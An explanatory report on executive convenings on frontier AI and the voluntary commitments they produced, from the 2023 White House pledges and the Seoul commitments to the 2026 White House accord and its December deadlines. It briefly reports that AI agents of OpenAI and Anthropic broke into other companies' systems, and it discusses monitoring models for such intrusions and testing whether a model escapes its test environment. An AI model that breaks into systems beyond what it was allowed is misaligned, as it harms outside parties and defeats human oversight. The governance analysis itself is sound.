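# Executive convenings and voluntary commitments in frontier AI governance

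## What executive convenings are, and which have been held on frontier AI

An executive convening is a meeting that a head of government or another part of the executive branch calls, outside any lawmaking procedure, to get companies or states to agree on something. Since May 2023, the governments of the United States and the United Kingdom, and later those of South Korea, France and India, have held several on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The guests are usually ministers from other countries or the heads of firms that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The meetings usually produce a short public text that no legislature votes on and that creates no legal duty of its own.

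People who follow the field disagree about what such texts are worth. After the latest American one, in September 2026, President Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risk. The dispute is about how quickly convenings produce results, whether companies then keep their promises, and who can compel them to.

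### The terms

"Frontier" is a relative word. A frontier model from 2023 is far behind the frontier now, so the governments that met at Bletchley Park that year defined frontier AI by comparison, as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. They also included some narrow systems that could do similar harm. A relative definition suits a declaration better than a rule, because a company needs to know in advance whether a rule covers its model. American officials ran into this problem in August 2026, when they drew up a testing scheme. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing, who said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk", two of the conditions for coverage, had a clear definition.

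A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by a company that no statute requires it to make. The term does not imply any particular motive. A company may sign out of conviction, because it fears that refusing will lead to a law (usually called regulatory threat), or because the president at the meeting has influence over its export licences and government contracts.

A binding rule is a duty set by statute or regulation, with a body that can enforce it. Politicians and reporters use "binding" more loosely. Trump called the September 2026 text "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it. In December the task force that oversees the text agreed deadlines with the companies, the earliest being 31 December 2026. LaCasse also called these deadlines binding in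 *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but added that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses one. A deadline makes a promise easier to check, but without a statute and an enforcer the promise is still a pledge.

### Why an executive convenes

The ordinary ways of making a rule are slow, and the White House does not control them alone. An American statute needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and normally the president's signature. An agency can issue a regulation only if a statute gives it the power, and it must usually publish a draft and take public comments first. An executive order is quicker, but it directs officials and does not by itself oblige a private company to do anything. When Trump ordered his officials in June 2026 to create a framework for reviewing frontier models, the White House had to invite the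 companies in and ask them to take part.

The convener of a meeting needs no legal power to compel anyone, because the meeting compels nobody. Similarly, a summit declaration between states needs no ratification, while a treaty generally does.

The events of September 2026 illustrate the appeal of executive convenings. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken from 17 to 20 September, in which about 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Midterm elections were five weeks away. Congress was at an impasse, Trump opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical change had overtaken the proposals of the House's AI task force and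 that consensus was "elusive". On 29 September Trump hosted the chief executives at a closed-door lunch and posted a signed text on social media the same day.

Administrations differ in the purpose they give these texts. The Biden administration presented its 2023 commitments as immediate steps for companies while it worked on regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read the 2026 text as making self-regulation Washington's official response, while leaving tougher rules possible through a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the text but called it only "a start", whereas Sacks treated it as complete.

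Convenings bypass the procedures that give outsiders a hearing. According to Nolan's source, only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the August 2026 framework. Smaller developers, and those that let anyone download their models, worry that the result will steer customers towards "government-approved" products from the large firms. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill to put frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework, objected that such decisions belong where they "can be seen and questioned". Guests can also have political ties to the host. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who attended the September lunch, had given a combined $25 million with his wife in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump. Lobbying and donations shape statutes as well, but a bill passes through stages at which its opponents can speak and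 vote.

### The convenings since May 2023

The table lists the main meetings. The last one does not meet the definition, for reasons explained below, but press coverage generally groups it with the others.

| Date and place | Convener | Who signed or agreed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2023, White House | Vice President Kamala Harris | Nobody signed. The heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI attended | No joint text |
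| 21 July 2023, White House | President Joe Biden | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with nine more companies by July 2024 | The 2023 White House commitments, eight promises |
| 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park | UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak | 28 countries and the EU | The Bletchley Declaration, and separately a promise on testing |
| 21–22 May 2024, Seoul | The South Korean and UK governments | 16 companies at first. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration | The Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the Seoul Declaration |
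| 10–11 February 2025, Paris | President Emmanuel Macron, with Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi as co-chair | About 60 countries and blocs, without the US and the UK | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| February 2026, New Delhi | Modi | 88 countries and international organisations at the first count | A leaders' declaration, and separate company commitments on usage data and multilingual testing |
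| 4 August 2026, White House | The Trump administration | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed. No public list | A voluntary framework for government review of models, unpublished |
| 29 September 2026, White House | President Donald Trump | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Trump himself | The 2026 White House accord, one page |
| 17 September 2026, Dumfries House, and 4 December 2026, Buckingham Palace | King Charles III | No published list of signatories | The ten Dumfries House Principles |

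Basu calls the September accord the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Duball calls the same document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super Intelligence" here means artificial intelligence in general, not a future machine that outthinks humanity. On the day of the signing, Trump told federal agencies to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence".

The table lists two kinds of meeting. At White House meetings, an administration seeks promises from companies, most of them American, about their own conduct. The summits that began at Bletchley are mainly gatherings of states, and any company pledges have been issued separately. Largely the same firms have taken part throughout. Five of the six companies in the September 2026 accord had also joined the 2023 commitments, and the sixth, xAI, signed commitments at the Seoul summit. Microsoft and Amazon signed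 in 2023 but are not on the 2026 list.

The summits have moved away from safety as more participants have joined. Their titles reflect the change, from Britain's AI Safety Summit to France's AI Action Summit and India's AI Impact Summit. The closing statement in Paris dealt largely with access, openness and sustainability, and the United States and Britain, the two governments that had done most for the safety agenda, declined to sign it. Britain said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. In his Paris speech, US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain and China all signed the closing statement. The Indian hosts won this broad support with a non-binding text about spreading the benefits of AI, which required little of the signatories.

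### What the Bletchley Declaration was

The Bletchley Declaration is a statement by 28 governments, including China and the United States, and the European Union, published on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit. AI companies were not parties to it, though writers often describe it as something they agreed to. In it the governments accepted that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or failures of control. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in their own countries suited to those risks, cooperating where they could. They also agreed to meet again.

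On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, and a number of leading developers backed a plan for governments to help test models before and after release. When people say a company broke a promise it made at Bletchley, they mean this testing plan. In the Declaration, the governments urged developers to be transparent and to test their systems, but no company signed it, and its only commitments are the governments' own. Whether the summit worked is therefore a separate question for governments and for companies.

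### Cases at the edge of the definition

The August 2026 meeting counts as an executive convening because the White House called it, no lawmaking procedure was under way, and the companies agreed to something. The agreement is not a voluntary commitment, because that requires a public promise and the administration does not plan to publish this one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the framework was a rulebook, not a "handshake deal", and that a rulebook known only to the companies "doesn't work". The arrangement may work well between officials and developers, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept to it.

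The Frontier Model Forum is not an executive convening, because its members are all companies and no government called them together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, days after signing the White House commitments, to share research and good practice on safety. Although a convening prompted the Forum's creation, its members' agreements there are industry self-regulation.

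The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also falls outside this scope. Companies choose whether to sign it, as they would a pledge. But the EU's AI Act provides for the code as one way for developers to show that they meet binding duties, which apply whether or not they sign, so the code belongs with binding rules.

On 17 September 2026 King Charles received AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland, the headquarters of his charity, The King's Foundation. *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) puts the number invited at about 30. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended, as did Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to *The king and AI* (Chan, 2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, organised the day. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for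 human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation then developed the Dumfries House Principles in confidential talks with the participants and published them on 4 December. Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended the reception at Buckingham Palace.

Three of the ten principles concern what AI is for: it is an engine of human progress, it must serve people and the environment, and the principles apply in both the physical and digital worlds. Four deal with power and safety: prudence at the frontier is common sense, power should not be unaccountable, human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate", and AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. The last three call for fairly shared benefits and burdens, more fulfilling work, and better education for the young and the disadvantaged.

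The King's convening resembles an executive one, and LaCasse's headline credits "UK" with securing the pledges, but a British monarch is head of state and does not govern. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), political power lies with elected leaders, while the monarchy can nudge policymakers and business leaders behind the scenes. When a president or prime minister asks companies for a promise, they know that the same person can later propose a law. The King has prestige but cannot make that threat. The meeting Burnham plans for November 2027, where he hopes G20 leaders will ratify a global agreement on AI, would clearly count as an executive convening.

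It is also doubtful whether the principles are pledges. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "signatories". The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says only that people from these firms contributed (Google through Google DeepMind), lists no signatories, and says the aim is not "to prescribe a regulatory system". OpenAI's George Osborne said there that the company "welcomes" the principles, which is much weaker than committing to follow them.

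Thesis9's unsigned explainer *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) argues that the principles still have some use because journalists and campaigners can quote them back at a company that ignores them. The argument is strongest for the "practical implications" attached to each principle. One is that people should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions in areas such as health and justice. Whether a company offers that appeal is a yes-or-no question. By contrast, "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" names no company, action or date, so it is hard to see how anyone could show that a developer had broken it.

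## What the pledges oblige companies to do

The promise of an appeal to a human is more precise than the call for prudence. Precision is one of three measures that scholars use to judge how closely an agreement resembles law. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues proposed the three measures in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000) for the study of world politics, where many agreements have only some features of law.

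Obligation is how far a rule or promise legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given a third party, such as a court or agency, to interpret and apply the rules. Each is a matter of degree, and an agreement can score high on one and low on another. A law requiring drivers to take reasonable care is binding and leaves disputes to the courts, but it is imprecise. A neighbour's promise to return a ladder by noon on Saturday is precise but creates no legal duty. Scholars who use this scheme rate delegation as low when a body only helps the parties bargain, moderate when it gathers information and monitors them, and high when it can judge disputes or act on its own authority.

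Abbott and colleagues' definition of obligation covers "states or other actors", so the measures can also be used for companies. They need one adjustment, because companies, unlike states, are subject to national law, which may attach consequences to a promise even if the promise itself creates no duty. The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has previously treated a company's failure to keep certain public promises as an unfair or deceptive practice.

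Precision matters most when a commitment is voluntary. If no court will enforce it, the pressure to comply has to come from people who notice a breach, and they can do that only if the commitment is specific enough for them to tell when a company has broken it.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made the first set of pledges on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

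The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full wording of the pledges, which uses the terms "red-teaming" and "model weights." Red-teaming is testing in which people attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who obtains them can run it.

| Promise | Most definite duty in the full text | Could an outsider check it? |
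|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, internally and externally, for misuse, societal risks and national security risks | A detailed testing regime, drawing on independent experts, for all major public releases within scope | In part, because companies must publish their procedures |
| 2. Work toward sharing information on risks with other companies and governments | Set up or join a forum that develops shared safety standards | Membership, yes. What the members share, no |
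| 3. Invest in security for unreleased model weights | Limit access to staff whose jobs require it, run an insider-threat programme and keep the weights in a secure environment | No, short of a leak or an inside source |
| 4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme | Yes |
| 5. Let users tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated | Watermarks or data on the content's origin, plus a tool to check whether it came from the company's system | Yes, though there is no date |
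| 6. Report publicly on models' capabilities, limits and appropriate uses | A report on every significant new public release within scope, with safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests | Yes |
| 7. Prioritise research on societal risks | None. Companies "commit generally" to empowering safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children | No |
| 8. Develop and deploy frontier AI to help address society's greatest challenges | Support for research on problems such as climate change and cancer, and for education and training | Hardly. A company could satisfy it by carrying on as usual |

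About half the pledges lead to something visible, such as a report or a bounty programme. The first pledge, on testing, has the most technical detail. Companies agreed to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the effects of giving models tools, including control of physical systems; the ability of models to copy themselves; and bias and discrimination. The pledge sets no minimum amount of testing and does not define what result would count as a failure.

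The commitments also do not link bad test results to the decision to release a model. Within weeks, Ee and O'Brien of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank, pointed this out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. They wrote that the commitments did not specify whether senior managers had to see the red-team results before approving a release. Nor did the commitments specify whether outside experts would examine the final version of a model or an earlier one that might change in further training. Ee and O'Brien also found no criteria for deciding when to publish model weights, a question on which Meta and most of the other signatories disagreed. Under the wording of the first promise, a company could find that its model gave real help with a biological weapon, describe its testing procedure in a report, and release the model without breaking the promise.

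The full text of the commitments differs from the fact sheet that the White House put out on the same day. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces the fact sheet as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). According to the fact sheet, companies will test their systems "before their release" and ensure that users know when content is AI-generated. In the full text, the testing is "for all major public releases", with no mention of timing, and the duty to mark content applies only to sound and images. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that this excludes text, including written disinformation. A critic who relies on the fact sheet could therefore accuse a company of breaking promises that the full text does not contain.

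The scope clause is harder still to apply. Promises about particular models cover only generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples given of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. The pledges do not define overall power, and "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the promises have covered practically every leading model since. If it means the time of each release, they do not require a company to report on or red-team a model slightly weaker than a rival's best.

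Officials changed the clause on which models are covered for the companies that joined in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applies the promises to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. That probably widened their reach, since several of the newcomers were well behind OpenAI and Google and might never have built a model that met the July test. The September text also added qualifications. Red-teaming and information sharing must be consistent with privacy law and contractual obligations, a company need only consider the five risk areas "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and the preamble recognises that different companies have different responsibilities. A company could use the exception for contracts to limit its own duties, because it chooses which contracts to sign.

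The companies "intend" to honour the commitments until regulation covering "substantially the same issues" takes effect. The clause gives no date and does not specify whose regulations would count. A US federal statute clearly would, but it is debatable whether the EU's AI Act or a state law would release a company, and from which of the eight promises. Since no such federal statute exists, the most natural reading is that the commitments still stand.

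By the three measures, the 2023 commitments are low on obligation and mixed on precision, and they involve almost no delegation. The nearest thing to a third party is the forum in the second promise, which the companies can set up and run themselves. The Biden administration itself called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

### The Seoul commitments

Ten months later the British and South Korean governments obtained a different kind of pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, initially from 16 organisations. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety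 Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has listed additional organisations since 7 February 2025.

Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it measures severe risks and what it does when they pass a certain point. This gave outsiders a document and a deadline to check, which the 2023 text had not. The commitments cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, which closes part of the 2023 gap by including a model that only equals its best rival.

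AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes:

- Outcome 1 is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. They will assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training (paragraph I); set thresholds of intolerable risk (II); explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds (III); set out what they will do if a model reaches one (IV); and keep investing in their ability to do all this (V).
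- Outcome 2 is accountability. Companies will adhere to the first five paragraphs and assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work (VI).
- Outcome 3 is transparency. Companies will publish how they are implementing the commitments (VII) and explain how outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their compliance (VIII).

The signatories also reaffirmed a list of "current best practices" that closely follows the eight promises of 2023, from red-teaming to work on the world's greatest challenges. xAI, Mistral, Zhipu and others that had never dealt with the Biden White House thus accepted a shorter version of its commitments, without the details about bounties and reports.

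The central commitments in the Seoul text are in paragraphs II to IV, which a hypothetical case can illustrate. Suppose a company states in its framework that it would be intolerable for a model to enable someone without scientific training to make a biological weapon. It must explain how it chose that threshold and give specific examples of situations that would cross it. It then tests a new model and finds that it does enable this. The company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse such requests and filtering its answers, and assesses the remaining risk. It may go ahead if that risk is below the threshold, but if no safeguard can bring it below, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

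None of the eight promises of 2023 goes nearly this far. This promise applies to development as well as deployment, so a company could not continue training a dangerous model on the grounds that the public had no access to it. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), put the promise at the top. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, singled it out for praise but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

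Everything before the final step, however, is up to the company. It chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the remaining risk. Governments contribute to the threshold only "as appropriate". If two companies build identical models, the more cautious one may have to abandon its model while the other sells its own, and both will have honoured the Seoul commitments. One useful constraint is that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A company that defines its limit as "unacceptable danger" has arguably fallen short of this.

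Companies may also change their approach later. The signatories said that their ways of meeting the three outcomes might evolve with the science, and that they would publish any changes and the reasons for them. This flexibility may be justified, because methods for measuring dangerous capabilities were immature in 2024 and a limit fixed then could have turned out to be meaningless. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, counted the flexibility among the merits of the commitments, and OpenAI's Anna Makanju was "particularly glad" of the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science. But a company has the strongest incentive to decide that its threshold was wrong when it is close to reaching it. If it raises the limit and explains why, it has probably not violated the text of the commitments, although it has weakened the promise that people thought they had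 received.

Paragraph VII also lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company makes that judgment itself. It should still give the details to trusted parties such as its home government, again "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII asks companies to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so a company that involves none can comply by saying so.

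The signatories used firm verbs ("undertake", "will", "commit") but labelled the pledges "voluntary", so the pledges create little obligation. The text is precise in calling for a framework but vague about how much risk the framework may allow. No third party has authority to interpret the text, and outside evaluators can only give a company results to consider.

### The 2026 White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is far shorter than either predecessor, at fewer than 400 words according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The version Trump posted is two pages long, and one of those pages is signatures (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Besides Trump, the signatories were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI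 and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft's absence from the signatories is notable because it develops its own models and holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Most of the wording is in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company is to set up four layers of controls and audits:

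1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (whether they behave as their developers want) during training and deployment. These should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that somebody fixes any problems.
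3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write updated standards and best practices, without specifying how often.

The arrangement resembles financial oversight at large companies, where managers, internal auditors, an outside firm and a board committee check one another's work. This accord is stricter than the earlier texts in one respect, because it requires an outsider to examine a company's whole system of controls. The 2023 signatories had to draw on independent experts for red-teaming, and the Seoul signatories had to consider outside evaluations as appropriate.

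The auditor, though, examines whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company itself decides what is intended. A financial auditor checks accounts against accounting standards that the client did not write, but the accord has no such external standard. If a company decides to scan one in a thousand of its model's actions for signs of hacking, and its software reliably does so, the auditor can report that the controls are operating as intended. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer whom AFP interviewed, considered the audit the strongest measure in the document but did not expect it to prevent incidents.

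The hacking clause responds to intrusions that signatories had already disclosed, four of them by Anthropic's Claude models, as Mascellino reported. Its wording allows two readings. On the first, a company breaks its promise as soon as its model gets into another outside system, which would make this the easiest clause in the accord to check. On the second, the company promised only to maintain controls meant to prevent intrusions, so an intrusion would not prove a breach if the controls were "robust". On either reading, outsiders would need to hear of the intrusion, and the four layers do not require companies to report one.

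The accord's layers do not require companies to publish audits, although the signatories stated that the layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. The accord also has nothing like the Seoul promise to abandon a model. A board committee that receives an alarming report must see that the company deals with the problem, but the company may keep selling the model in the meantime.

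In the accord's last paragraph, the companies concede that governments might eventually have good reason to "codify these steps", but they commit to the controls and audits whether or not anyone requires them. The accord presents legislation as a possibility, whereas the White House presented it as an intention in 2023, when it wrote that managing the risks "will require new laws". However, the accord has no expiry clause, so a company cannot argue that a new regulation has released it.

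Obligation is therefore as low as before, whatever moral force Trump's "morally binding" may add. The accord scores slightly higher than its predecessors on delegation because an auditor is a third party, but the company selects and pays the auditor, whose opinion binds nobody. Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. This led to the Super Intelligence Force, the government task force that now oversees the accord. It has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

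### The deadlines set in December

The accord had no dates when it was signed. The White House published some on 3 December 2026, after the task force met with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates and lists SpaceX in place of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | Layer of the accord |
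|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | External auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to convene an independent committee of directors to check compliance | Board committee |

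These dates make the accord considerably more precise. For example, whether each of the six companies has an auditor on New Year's Day is a yes-or-no question. The roadmap is the easiest item to verify because the companies have to announce it. For the other two December items, outsiders will depend on the companies or the White House for confirmation.

The dates do less to define what the companies must do. Auditors have no deadline to start or finish their work, so a company that signs a contract on 31 December and gives the auditor nothing to do until the summer will have met its target. The "minimum" standards due in January are internal, so six companies could set six different minimums. The board meeting is the weakest item in the table because companies only "aim" to hold it. A company that holds no meeting can say that it tried, although it has the power to convene a committee of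 its own directors and faces none of the scientific uncertainty that might excuse a missed technical target.

### Rewriting a vague clause

The third layer of the accord, on external auditors, shows how much has to go into a promise before a stranger can test it. As signed, it amounts to this: each company will partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. The December version adds a date for hiring the auditor. A version that an outsider could check from start to finish might read as follows, with figures chosen only for illustration:

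> By 31 December 2026 the company will publish the name of an external auditor that holds no stake in the company and earns less than a tenth of its income from it. Before the company releases a model that outperforms its best released model on the tests named in its safety framework, the auditor will examine the final version and try to make it reach computer systems outside the test environment. The auditor will publish its findings by the day of release, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The company will not release the model until the auditor confirms in writing that the company has fixed every fault the auditor rated as serious.

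The original has no test of independence, so a firm that depends on the company's fees could qualify. The rewrite adds a test that anyone with access to the auditor's accounts could apply. One audit in 2027 would satisfy the original, however many models followed. The rewrite requires an audit for each stronger release and specifies the final version, which deals with the worry that Ee and O'Brien raised in 2023. It replaces "as intended" with a task that has an observable outcome, which is whether the model gets out of its test environment. It also adds a publication requirement and, in the last sentence, a consequence for a bad result.

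A reporter could now compare the date on the auditor's findings with the date of release. The one remaining judgement is what counts as "serious", and the auditor makes it. Making the clause more precise has therefore also increased delegation, because the company no longer has the final word on its own product.

Under such a clause, an auditor who tests only for escapes from the test environment may overlook other dangers, and a company that has passed the test may feel no need to look further. A fixed list of tests would also have dated as fast as the models that defined the frontier in the 2023 text, which now look primitive. These are good reasons to keep technical targets flexible, but they give little reason to leave out procedural details. The name of an auditor, the date of a report and the rule that a serious fault delays a release do not depend on the state of the science.

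Companies might also decline to sign anything so exact, partly for legal reasons. The rewritten pledge is as voluntary as the original, but a regulator could more easily prove that a company had deceived the public about a named report than about its "robust" controls.

### The three texts side by side

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the first signatories of all three texts. As worded, their promises are cumulative, because the companies meant the 2023 commitments to last until regulation arrives, the Seoul text briefly repeats most of them, and the four layers of the 2026 text cover different ground. The four companies have therefore promised to publish reports on their models, to abandon a model that exceeds their own risk limits, and to let an outsider inspect their controls. Microsoft and Amazon have made only the first two of these promises.

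| | 2023 White House commitments | Seoul commitments, 2024 | 2026 White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | 16 companies at first, more by February 2025 | 6 companies and President Trump |
| Models covered | Stronger than the industry frontier (July version) or than the company's own best (September version) | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | "Frontier models" |
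| Dates | None | Safety framework due by the Paris summit, February 2025 | None at signing. Since December, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Duration | Until regulations cover substantially the same issues | Not stated. Approaches may evolve if companies explain why | Not stated. Companies commit whether or not law follows |
| Obligation | Low | Low | Low |
| Precision | High on reports, forums and bounties, low on security and research | High on publishing a framework, low on how much risk it may allow | Low at signing, higher on dates since December |
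| Delegation | Almost none | Almost none. Governments and evaluators may give input | Low. The company hires its own auditor, and the task force has no statutory authority |
| Must a company ever withhold a model? | No | Yes, if it cannot keep risks below the thresholds that it set itself | No |
| What must it publish? | Reports on significant new models and on testing procedures | A safety framework, and how the company is implementing it | Only the roadmap agreed in December |

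## How fast convenings produce results

Meta, OpenAI and the other signatories of the 2026 accord agreed on its text in five days, then took another 65 to attach any dates to it. The speed of a convening therefore depends on which interval is measured. The time from the first meeting to an agreed text shows how quickly a government can collect signatures, and the time from the text to the first due date shows how soon a company is due to deliver anything. The time from the text to a change in conduct that outsiders can see matters most for safety, but it is hard to measure because companies change course for many reasons.

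*Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the White House lunch. If the halt had come two days later, it would have looked like the accord's first result.

### How the companies drafted the 2026 accord

On Thursday 24 September 2026 Trump gave a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. NPR's *Trump's state dinner for Xi features sea bass* (2026) described a guest list full of technology executives. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson and that their conversation produced the idea for the accord.

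*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the next few days, combining reporting from Semafor and Politico. Zuckerberg spoke to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump, and circulated a draft before the lunch on 29 September. Huang helped gather support among the guests. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch. All of this rests on anonymous sources, though Semafor had three and Politico five. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

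The speed probably explains some of the accord's content. Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from calls to slow AI development, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei was among the most prominent people making them. Both signed the accord five days after the dinner, and it contains nothing about the pace of development. Zuckerberg described it as an accord "that the whole industry could come to". In less than a week, six rival companies can agree on points that none of them needs to think over, but harder questions have to wait. On the day of the signing, Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

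After the signing, the government organized a task force and set deadlines. By 4 October, day 5, Trump had named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* on 15 October, day 16, that the task force had formally adopted its charter. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it began with a 120-day limit, which would end in mid-February 2027 if counted from the charter. The task force also told the companies to report incidents, which the accord's four layers do not require. A meeting with the companies on 3 December, day 65, produced the due dates, the earliest of which is 31 December, day 93.

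### The earlier convenings

In 2023 Vice President Harris met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May, and seven companies announced the White House commitments on 21 July, 78 days later. The text had no dates, and the White House said only that the companies were undertaking the promises "immediately", which set a starting point but no deadline. Eight more companies joined 53 days after the July announcement, and Apple joined after a year.

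The Bletchley summit took about five months to organise, from Rishi Sunak's announcement in early June 2023 to the Declaration on 1 November. It gave companies no deadline. The Seoul commitments were signed on 21 May 2024, 201 days after the Bletchley summit ended. Drafting has no obvious starting point, so 201 days is an upper limit on how long it took, and the British and South Korean governments were planning the next summit for much of that time. Companies then had 265 days to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. That is the most time allowed by any convening with a deadline, although a company starting from nothing had more to do than one that only has to hire an auditor.

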